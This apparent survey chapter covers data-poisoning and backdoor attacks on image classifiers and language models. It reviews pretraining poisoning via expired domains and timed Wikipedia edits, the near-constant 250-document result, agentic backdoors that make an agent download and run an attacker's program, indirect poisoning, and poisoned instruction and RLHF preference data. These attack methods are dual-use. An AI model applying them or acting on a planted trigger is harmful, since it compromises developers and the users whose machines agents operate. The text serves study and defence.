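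Each step of gradient matching uses only the poisoned images, so the computation per step does not grow with the rest of the dataset. This let Geiping and colleagues attack ImageNet, using a public pretrained model as the surrogate. Designing the poison took less than four hours of GPU time, compared with an estimated 500 days or more for MetaPoison. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8, the attack succeeded on 80% of targets against a newly trained ResNet-18. They also attacked Cloud AutoML, with 0.1% of the images poisoned and pixel changes of up to 32. The attacker's label was among the service's top five predictions in all five runs but came first in only one.

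These percentages make the attacks seem smaller than they are. All the poisoned images come from the class that the attacker wants the model to predict, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so one class is about 0.1% of the dataset. Poisoning 0.05% of the dataset therefore means altering about half the images in that class. The ImageNet figures are rough, because they come from ten targets with one trained network each.

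### Backdoors with correct labels

A clean-label backdoor poses a different problem for the attacker, because the network can classify correctly labelled speed-limit signs without using the sticker the attacker has put on them.

The two-feature classifier from the section on trigger backdoors shows how much slower learning becomes. Its score was $2s + wz$, where $s$ is $+1$ for a speed-limit sign, $z$ is 1 if there is a sticker, and the backdoor works once $w$ exceeds 2. A stop sign with the wrong label gave a slope of $-1/(1+e^{\,w-2})$ in $w$. A speed-limit sign with the right label gives

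$$-\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,w+2}}$$

The slope is still negative, so $w$ still rises, but at $w = 0$ it is about a seventh as steep. With 1% of the examples poisoned, $w$ passes 2 after roughly 4,900 steps instead of 290.

**Label-consistent attacks.** Turner and colleagues (2019) made the poisoned images harder to classify by their content. The attacker uses a surrogate model to find small pixel changes that raise the loss on the correct label, then adds the trigger. In the two-feature example, changes that reduce $s$ from 1 to 0 on the poisoned signs cut the time to about 840 steps. An annotator still sees a speed-limit sign, but the training images contain the trigger.

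**Hidden triggers.** Saha and colleagues (2020) used feature collision to keep the trigger out of the training set. The attacker alters an image of a speed-limit sign until its features match those of a stop sign with a sticker. Training then associates those features with "speed limit", and the sticker first appears when the attacker uses the backdoor. Like other feature-collision attacks, this method depends on the victim's features staying close to the surrogate's.

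**Sleeper Agent** (Souri et al., 2021) uses gradient matching for the same purpose. The attacker computes the gradient that stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" would produce, then alters images of ordinary speed-limit signs so that their gradient points in the same direction. Retraining the surrogate on the current poison several times during the search keeps the gradients close to those of a model trained on the poison. The attack does not depend on frozen features, so it can work on networks trained from scratch.

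**Checkerboard.** These three methods all need a surrogate. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, derived a trigger from general properties of photographs instead, without training a model or examining any data. They look for a pattern that stands out as much as possible from the natural variation between images. For a trigger $\alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is its strength and $\delta$ its pattern, they measure this by

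$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how much pixels vary and how closely they vary together.

A two-pixel example shows which triggers make $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ large. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Brightening both by one unit gives about 1.05, while brightening one and darkening the other by one unit gives 20. The second value is larger because neighbouring pixels in natural images usually have similar values. For a whole image, the same argument gives a pattern in which every pixel differs from its neighbours. Yang and colleagues prove that this pattern is the best one under a simplified model of $\Sigma$ in which only adjacent pixels are linked. Their proof covers how distinctive the trigger is, and they rely on experiments to show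 that networks learn it.

On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images with pixel changes of at most 10 gave an attack success rate of up to 95.7%. On IN-100, which has 100 classes, 520 images with changes of up to 16 gave over 83%. The attacker needs images from the target class to carry the trigger, so the overall poisoning rate can understate how much of that class is poisoned. The 520 images are 0.4% of IN-100 but, if its classes are equally large, about 40% of the target class. The 20 CIFAR-10 images are 0.4% of their class.

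### A common benchmark

Researchers had tested most of these attacks under conditions they chose themselves. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) reproduced the original set-ups of four of these attacks, then changed one condition at a time. The table gives success rates in percent, usually over 100 trials with randomly chosen images and classes.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Label-consistent | Hidden trigger |
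|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original set-up | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Normalised and augmented data, standard gradient descent | 51 | 12 or 19 | 1 | 11 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
| Features pretrained on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |

The paper gives both 12% and 19% for Convex Polytope in the second row. The 88% for Convex Polytope against ResNet-18 and the 86% for the label-consistent attack against a different architecture repeat the figures in the first row, because the original set-ups already met those conditions.

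**Training practice and architecture.** Data augmentation and the standard training method, which most developers would use anyway, severely weakened every attack except feature collision, whose success rate still fell by almost half. Feature collision and hidden-trigger attacks originally succeeded against variants of AlexNet, an older design that few developers would now choose, but did far worse against ResNet-18.

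**Pixel limits.** Some of the original attacks were not truly clean-label because they altered images too visibly. Feature collision had no firm limit on pixel changes and made one cat image unrecognisable. Convex Polytope allowed pixel values to change by about 25 and produced visibly noisy airplanes.

**The choice of target.** Earlier papers often tested a single pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success depends on the pair, but that the original pairs had not inflated the results. On random pairs instead of the original ones, the success rate rose from 80% to 92% for feature collision and from 83% to 88% for Convex Polytope. Success depended much more on the exact target image. Flipping it horizontally after training reduced the success rate from 92% to 7% for feature collision and from 88% to 40% for Convex Polytope. An attacker who wants a model to misclassify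 a physical object, such as a particular car, cannot know exactly which photograph the model will receive.

Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% and increased the dataset from 500 images to 50,000. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the label-consistent attack's rose from 6% to 92%. Which attack succeeds more often at a given poisoning rate can therefore depend on the size of the dataset.

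They then proposed a standard test with pixel changes of at most 8. In the fine-tuning version, the victim trains a final layer on frozen features learned from other data, using 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other version, the victim trains a model from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned.

| Attack | Fine-tuning, known network | Fine-tuning, unfamiliar networks | From scratch |
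|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 9% | 2% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 7% | 1% |
| Hidden trigger | 10% | 10% | about 2% |

Bullseye Polytope is clearly better than the other feature-based attacks when the attacker knows the network, but only slightly better on unfamiliar networks. This contradicts the claim that surrounding the target makes these attacks transfer reliably, at least with 25 poisons designed on a single surrogate. Using more poisons and more surrogates helps a great deal. With 250 poisons designed on several networks, ordinary feature collision succeeded against unfamiliar networks 69% of the time, compared with 37% for Convex Polytope.

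Gradient matching was the only attack that often worked against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but its success rate varied widely with the architecture. It succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18, the architecture used to design the poison, 25% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11. Geiping and colleagues report 36% for MobileNetV2 on the same benchmark, and they raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35% by using two surrogates of each architecture.

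The ranking changed on TinyImageNet, a dataset of small images in more classes. Against models trained from scratch, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching 32%, although with only 25 trials the difference could easily be chance. In both attacks, the attacker knew the victim's architecture.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked how many images an attacker might realistically supply. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. An attacker with one website probably could not poison half of an ImageNet class, but one who posts on many sites might supply more.

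### Feature matching against image generators

Text-to-image models learn from captioned pictures, and the caption serves as the label. Nightshade applies feature collision to these models. Shan and colleagues described it in 2023 and released it in January 2024 as a tool for artists who object to companies training on their work. The tool slightly alters the pixels of an accurately captioned picture of a dog so that the picture's features match those of a cat. A model trained on enough such pictures begins to draw cats when a user asks for dogs.

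Many generators are vulnerable to the attack because they learn to produce the compressed features computed by an image encoder, which often stays fixed while the generator trains. Training the generator therefore cannot correct the encoder's flaw, whereas training a classifier from scratch can correct such a flaw. Each concept also has far fewer training pictures than the dataset as a whole, so an attacker needs fewer poisoned ones. Shan and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt a single concept in Stable Diffusion XL.

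The protection proved fragile in later tests. In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster and colleagues trained a network on pictures with and without Nightshade's changes. The network recognised almost all the altered pictures and estimated the changes well enough to remove most of them. The Nightshade tool is public, so anyone can produce the examples needed to train such a network.

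## Backdoors planted in the pretraining data of language models

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token in a huge body of text, called a corpus, from the tokens before it. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so pretraining needs no annotators. An attacker who gets a document into the corpus therefore controls both the input and the answer in that document. The document can show a trigger followed by the behaviour the attacker wants.

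Developers collect most pretraining text from the web, often trillions of tokens, which is far too much to check by hand. Before release, they post-train the model to turn it into an assistant, usually with supervised fine-tuning on good answers followed by training on preferences between answers. A backdoor planted in pretraining is useful to the attacker only if it survives post-training.

### How outsiders get into a corpus

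Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make it hard to distribute the images themselves. Anyone training on such a dataset has to download the images, sometimes years after the maintainers collected the list. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys them can serve different images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of ten popular datasets was exposed to this attack. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images.

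People were still downloading these datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains for each one, served no images and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of real attacks in two of the datasets and found none.

To test whether controlling a tiny share of the images would be enough for an attack, researchers trained an image-and-text model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy. They could not change the captions. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. Another version made a safety filter label a chosen image as explicit more than 90% of the time.

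Text datasets often include periodic copies of Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is present when Wikipedia makes a copy stays in that copy. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could have timed edits to match. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that malicious changes could have entered 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. This estimate does not account for account bans and limits on the rate of editing, which would probably keep a real attacker well below it. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

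Both weaknesses have partial fixes. The maintainers of an image list can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download tool. However, resizing or re-encoding an image also changes its hash. Of the 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a strict check would discard more than 60% of them.

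Carlini and colleagues proposed protecting Wikipedia data by copying the articles in random order, or by holding each copy back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that editors undo about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. A general web crawl is harder to protect because it has no trusted earlier copy and no editors to undo changes.

Besides buying domains and editing Wikipedia, attackers can use public discussion interfaces to add text to web pages they don't own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines this method and introduces HalfLife, which estimates whether such text survives crawling and filtering.

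### The first pretraining experiments

It was unclear whether poison in the pretraining data would affect a finished chatbot, because pretraining is expensive and earlier researchers had mostly poisoned later stages of training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The attacker controlled 0.1% of these tokens, or 100 million. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

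They tested four attack goals separately. The poisoned documents looked like conversations between a user and an assistant, but their formats differed from the one used in post-training, since the attacker would not know that format.

| Goal | Trigger | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish ("denial of service") | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeat private text from the prompt | Yes | All but the smallest model leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
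| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Prefer one product, or one false claim, over another | No | Answers shifted towards the attacker's choice |

Poisoning that makes a model prefer a product or a false claim affects everyone who asks about the subject, so it is not a backdoor. The effect also extended to new wordings of the poisoned comparisons.

The failure on harmful requests is harder to interpret than it appears from the table, because the trigger did change the answers but often made them incoherent instead of harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which were trained on only about 5% of the model family's full dataset, may not have been capable enough to learn the behaviour.

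For gibberish, they also tried lower rates. The attack clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, which is 1 million tokens, but not at 0.0001%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a language model's pretraining data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their source dataset, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect almost 0.3% of the total. Their argument therefore relies on an optimistic estimate of how much of Wikipedia an attacker could poison. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens.

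### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount under a common rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data. The largest model therefore trained on almost 22 times as much text as the smallest.

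Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of text. They trained each combination with all three numbers of poisoned documents and three random seeds for each number, producing 72 models.

The attack again aimed to make the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is low for text that a model can predict easily and high for random text. They compared outputs for 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

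With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, and 500 also worked. A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
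| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the attack had required the same share of poisoned documents at every model size, and 250 were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

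The two-feature classifier from the section on trigger backdoors suggests a reason. When its poisoning rate was ten times lower, the backdoor took ten times as many steps to work, so the product of rate and steps stayed the same. A language model usually passes through most of its corpus once, so a corpus ten times as large takes ten times as many steps of the same size. If the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the rate falls tenfold and the product does not change. Manoj and Blum's bound is consistent with this, since it does not include the number of clean examples.

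This explanation does not account for forgetting. In the same classifier, a penalty on large weights pulled the backdoor's weight back towards zero, and the attack then worked only above a minimum poisoning rate. Whether a fixed number of poisoned documents can backdoor a language model, regardless of their share of the training data, therefore depends partly on how much of the backdoor the model forgets between them.

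### Order, density and forgetting

Souly and colleagues examined this with Pythia, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from such checkpoints, which takes much less compute than starting again. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German.

One experiment, starting halfway through pretraining, varied how often batches contained poisoned examples and what share of those batches was poisoned. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far, and the amount of clean data between poisoned batches made little difference.

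The attacker needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poison. A model takes only one step per batch, however many poisoned examples the batch contains. An attacker whose documents are scattered through a large corpus would rarely have this problem.

In another test, they trained the model on entirely poisoned batches, starting after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean pretraining batches. With the learning rate held constant, the attack success rate was high after four poisoned batches in every case, so four times as much clean pretraining did not make the model harder to poison. But four batches contain about 4,100 sequences, many more than 250 documents, which fits the suspicion that concentrating poison in a few batches is inefficient.

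Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Once the attack success rate had reached almost 100%, they trained the model for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. The rate fell by different amounts depending on how they had mixed in the poison, with no clear pattern. In one run, phrases resembling the trigger had sometimes set off the backdoor, but they rarely did after further clean training, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would be less likely to find the backdoor by chance.

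The researchers also simulated post-training by teaching the model to answer German questions in English, which reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. The examples they used directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer can provide such examples only for behaviours they already want to prevent. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training. The 250 documents are therefore enough to plant a backdoor in a pretrained model, but the backdoor may not last until users receive the model.

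### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning let Souly and colleagues vary the amount of clean data over a wider range. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed to plant the backdoor. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. When they taught it to switch languages, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at each of three dataset sizes.

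The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results, with $n$ the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The researchers therefore call the number "near-constant", but they caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

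Training settings mattered more than dataset size. Reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo from 20 to 90. The backdoor worked best when the poisoned examples were scattered at random through training, which is also how an outsider's examples are most likely to fall. When they all came first, the clean examples that followed largely removed the backdoor. Putting them at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but was ineffective when the learning rate fell towards zero, as it does in many training runs. All these counts are for poisoned examples drawn at random. The next section discusses examples selected for their effect on training.

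### Backdoors that make an agent act

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can directly affect a computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that write terminal commands. They used only clean data in post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time without changing the model.

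The poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing it:

- **Demonstrations** are imitation transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command.
- **Declarations** are ordinary-looking technical documents stating that the command belongs with the trigger, as if this were a fact about how some system works.

They also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it because it almost never occurs in normal text. The other was an ordinary string, a company's name in a file path, which can already be present on the victim's computer.

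Hu and colleagues ran each agent 32 times on every test prompt. Pass@32 is the share of prompts on which at least one of the 32 runs contained the malicious command. Pass@1 is the share of individual runs that contained it. The table gives both measures after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Poison | Trigger | Measure | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Ordinary string | Pass@32 | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
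| | | Pass@1 | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Declarations | Rare string | Pass@32 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| | | Pass@1 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Demonstrations | Ordinary string | Pass@32 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| | | Pass@1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Demonstrations | Rare string | Pass@32 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | | Pass@1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Pass@32 is a suitable measure when an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, but it makes a weak backdoor look stronger. With declarations and the rare string, the 4B agent issued the command in 1.8% of runs. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of success on each try, Pass@32 would have been about 44%. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on a small group of prompts.

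The backdoor was mostly dormant after pretraining, before the models had learned to hold a conversation. It emerged during supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages changed it little. For the 4B agent with declarations and the ordinary string, Pass@32 was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The trigger worked equally well with file paths that never appeared in the poison. Agents trained without poison never issued the command, and poisoned agents issued it in at most 0.06% of runs without the trigger. The poisoned agents' scores on ordinary tasks matched those of clean agents.

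Declarations worked much better than demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a habit of replying, which clean conversations in post-training can overwrite, whereas declarations teach an apparent fact that post-training never contradicts. They did not test this explanation directly. The declarations also came in 50 document styles, compared with 20 for the demonstrations, so greater variety may explain part of the gap. A filter that looks for suspicious chat transcripts would miss the declarations, even though they are the more effective poison.

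The difference between the triggers is also partly due to the tasks. The prompts with the ordinary string were requests to set up software, for which downloading and running a program is a natural response. Hu and colleagues excluded such tasks for the rare string, so the agent had to depart from the user's request.

Results varied considerably between training runs. For the 1.7B agent with declarations and the ordinary string, Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The averages for declarations all increased with model size, but three runs per size are too few to establish exactly how steep the increase is.

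### Poison that never contains the behaviour

Even the declarations include both the trigger and the command, so someone who knew what to look for could find them in the corpus. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither the prompt nor the response appears in its training data. They call this indirect data poisoning and intended it as a defence for dataset owners, who plant the secret and later check whether somebody else's model has trained on their data.

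Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching on images, and this method applies it to text. The owner looks for a different text whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would teach the model to give the secret response to the secret prompt.

Gradient descent works by making small changes, which are possible for pixel values but not for words. Bouaziz and colleagues therefore replaced each token in the poisoned text with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. They adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent and then drew actual tokens from them.

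The researchers designed the poison on one pretrained model and tested it on new models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which they trained from different random starting points. They poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens. The owner had to know the new model's architecture and its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. An outsider may not know either for a commercial model.

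The test checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model that has never seen the dataset passes by luck with a probability of 20/49,136, or about 0.04%, per token. In one experiment, the owner planted four secrets with one-token responses. The probability of all four passing by luck is

$$\left(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^4 \approx 3 \times 10^{-14}$$

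which is close to the smallest value that Bouaziz and colleagues report for that experiment, $10^{-14}$. With longer responses, they obtained probabilities below $10^{-55}$.

These figures are very strong evidence that a model trained on the data, but not that the backdoor is powerful, because a token can be among the model's top 20 predictions and still rarely appear in its output. An attacker who wanted an agent to issue a whole command would need a much stronger effect. The experiment also shows that searching a corpus for a known trigger or response cannot rule out poisoning.

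### Number or share

The claim that an attacker needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents as the clean data grows is best supported for simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues tested gibberish in full pretraining runs, language switching in resumed runs, and language switching and harmful compliance in fine-tuning. The claim does not imply that 250 documents are enough for every behaviour.

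Their pretraining test was also coarse. At every model size, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, so the number needed could have grown by up to 2.5 times between the smallest and largest models without being detected. The experiments do rule out a requirement proportional to the data, which would have grown almost 22 times. Model size and data increased together in the main comparison, and a larger model may learn more from each document. The runs with half and double the data partly separate the effects of model size and data, but only for the two smaller models.

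Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with a threshold of this kind. Their gibberish attack needed between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens to clearly survive post-training, and Souly and colleagues' successful attack used 420,000. However, Zhang and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens for every model, so they could not separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

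The main experiments by Hu and colleagues have the same limitation. Their corpus is fixed at 100 billion tokens, so lowering the poisoning rate tenfold also removes nine-tenths of the poisoned documents, and either change could explain a weaker attack. In a few additional runs with declarations, they separated the two by keeping the number of poisoned documents constant while the corpus grew, training one model per condition. The table combines these runs with their low-rate runs on the 4B model, all for the rare string.

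| Poisoned documents | Model and corpus | Poisoning rate by tokens | Pass@32 after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4B, 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 4B, 100 billion tokens | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 250 | 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
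| 250 | 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | 0.0001% | 0.0% |

With 50,000 documents, neither the number nor the rate alone determined the result. The middle model did far better than the other two, but this may have been chance, since repeated runs differed so much elsewhere. Three more runs with 250 documents and the ordinary string also gave 0.0%.

These failures are consistent with the success of 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Producing gibberish is much easier than issuing an exact command, and Hu and colleagues measured their backdoor after post-training. Hu and colleagues' documents were also shorter. The rates in the table imply about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as many as in the gibberish experiment. No one has tested whether documents or tokens are the better unit for comparing these attacks.

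The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, far below the scale of the largest commercial models. Its poisoned documents were about 1 billion tokens apart on average. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be 40 billion tokens apart, and the model might forget more between them. If the number of poisoned documents needed kept growing at the fastest rate consistent with Souly and colleagues' results, an attacker would need about three times as many at that scale, but this estimate extrapolates the trend over a further 38-fold increase in data.

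Souly et al. and Hu et al. both expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but no public study appears to have planted a backdoor in the pretraining data of a frontier-scale model and tested whether it remained in the finished product. Commercial training includes steps that these experiments omitted, such as a late phase of pretraining that gives more weight to high-quality text. Zhang et al. propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which survive.

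## Backdoors planted in fine-tuning and preference data

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant using datasets far smaller than the pretraining corpus. These datasets often include work by people the developers have never met.

In instruction data, each example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce that answer. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reports that developers build these datasets by merging existing ones, generating examples with other language models or having people write them. Someone who contributes to a public collection can write both the prompt and the answer, so a single example can contain a trigger and the behaviour it should set off.

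Preference data consists of prompts with two answers each and a label for the better answer. The developer first trains a reward model $r$, which gives every answer a number. If $a^+$ is the preferred answer to a prompt $p$ and $a^-$ the rejected one, training minimises

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(p,a^+)\,-\,r(p,a^-))}\right)$$

which is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. Reinforcement learning, often with an algorithm called PPO, then adjusts the language model so that its own answers earn high rewards. The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

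In one common way of collecting preference data, an annotator writes the prompt, a model generates two answers, and the annotator picks one. A dishonest annotator can put a trigger in the prompt and pick the worse answer, but cannot write the answers. The annotator has no further input during reinforcement learning, because the reward model rates the answers.

### Poisoned instructions

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues tested whether a contributor to the training data could make a model misjudge any text that mentions a chosen name. They fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, using roughly 500 examples from each. In the main test, they added 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, across five of the datasets. These were negative texts that contained the name but were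 labelled "positive".

The researchers then tested the models on negative texts containing the name, taken from 13 tasks that were absent from training. The 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of them as positive, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. A clean-label version of the attack, using correctly labelled positive texts, reached 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

To choose the poison, Wan and colleagues imagined a linear classifier that adds up a weight for every word. If a text contains the name $n$ times, has a total score of $s$ and carries the label "positive", the slope of the loss in the name's weight is

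$$-\frac{n}{1+e^{s}}$$

This is the slope from the two-feature classifier in the section on trigger backdoors, with a count of the name's mentions in place of the sticker. It is steepest for texts that repeat the name and otherwise look negative. The researchers didn't train such a classifier; they ranked texts by the number of mentions and by how negative an existing language model scored them. On unseen toxicity tasks, 100 examples chosen by this ranking caused 70.7% of texts to be misclassified, against 37.7% for random examples. On unseen sentiment tasks, however, the random examples caused more errors, 83.8% against 69.2%.

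Wan and colleagues also tried to make models fail at any task whose input contained the name, such as translation or summarising. They poisoned some of 756 training tasks and tested on 119 others. The most effective poisoned answer repeated the name, although the poisoned models often produced a single character instead. Spreading the poisoned examples over many tasks mattered more than adding examples. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, scores on texts with the name fell by 10.6 points, slightly more than the 8.1-point fall for a clean model. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

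### Poisoned preferences

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a dishonest annotator who wants to plant a trigger that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request. Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack with about 42,500 public comparisons in which annotators had picked the less harmful answer. They added a trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the labels on those comparisons, then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

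| Share of comparisons poisoned | 7B reward model's accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Accuracy here means how often the reward model gives the less harmful answer the higher reward. A model that reversed all its clean judgements would score about 27%, so the reversal is nearly complete when 5% of the comparisons are poisoned. Poisoning only 0.5% of them, or 212 comparisons, already takes the reward model about two-thirds of the way there.

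The language model trained with these rewards was harder to poison. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when the annotator had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100).

A simple case suggests why. Suppose that before reinforcement learning the model gives a harmful answer to a share $q = 0.01$ of triggered prompts, and that the poisoned reward model rates this answer higher than the harmless one by $\Delta$. The average reward is then $q\Delta$ plus a constant, and its slope in the log-odds of the harmful answer is

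$$q(1-q)\,\Delta \approx 0.0099\,\Delta$$

Supervised fine-tuning on the harmful answer would give a slope of $1-q$, or 0.99. If $\Delta$ is 1, that is a hundred times as steep as the slope under reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that the model produces, and at first the model almost never produces the harmful one.

PPO training usually includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. At the optimum, this penalty lets the log-odds rise by $\Delta/\beta$, so the harmful answer becomes the more likely one only if the reward difference $\Delta$ exceeds about $4.6\beta$. The accuracy figures in the table don't show the size of $\Delta$. Rando and Tramèr found that it grew with the poisoning rate. More poison also meant more triggered prompts during reinforcement learning, because they used the same prompts in both stages.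 A developer who used fresh prompts for reinforcement learning would prevent this increase in triggered prompts.

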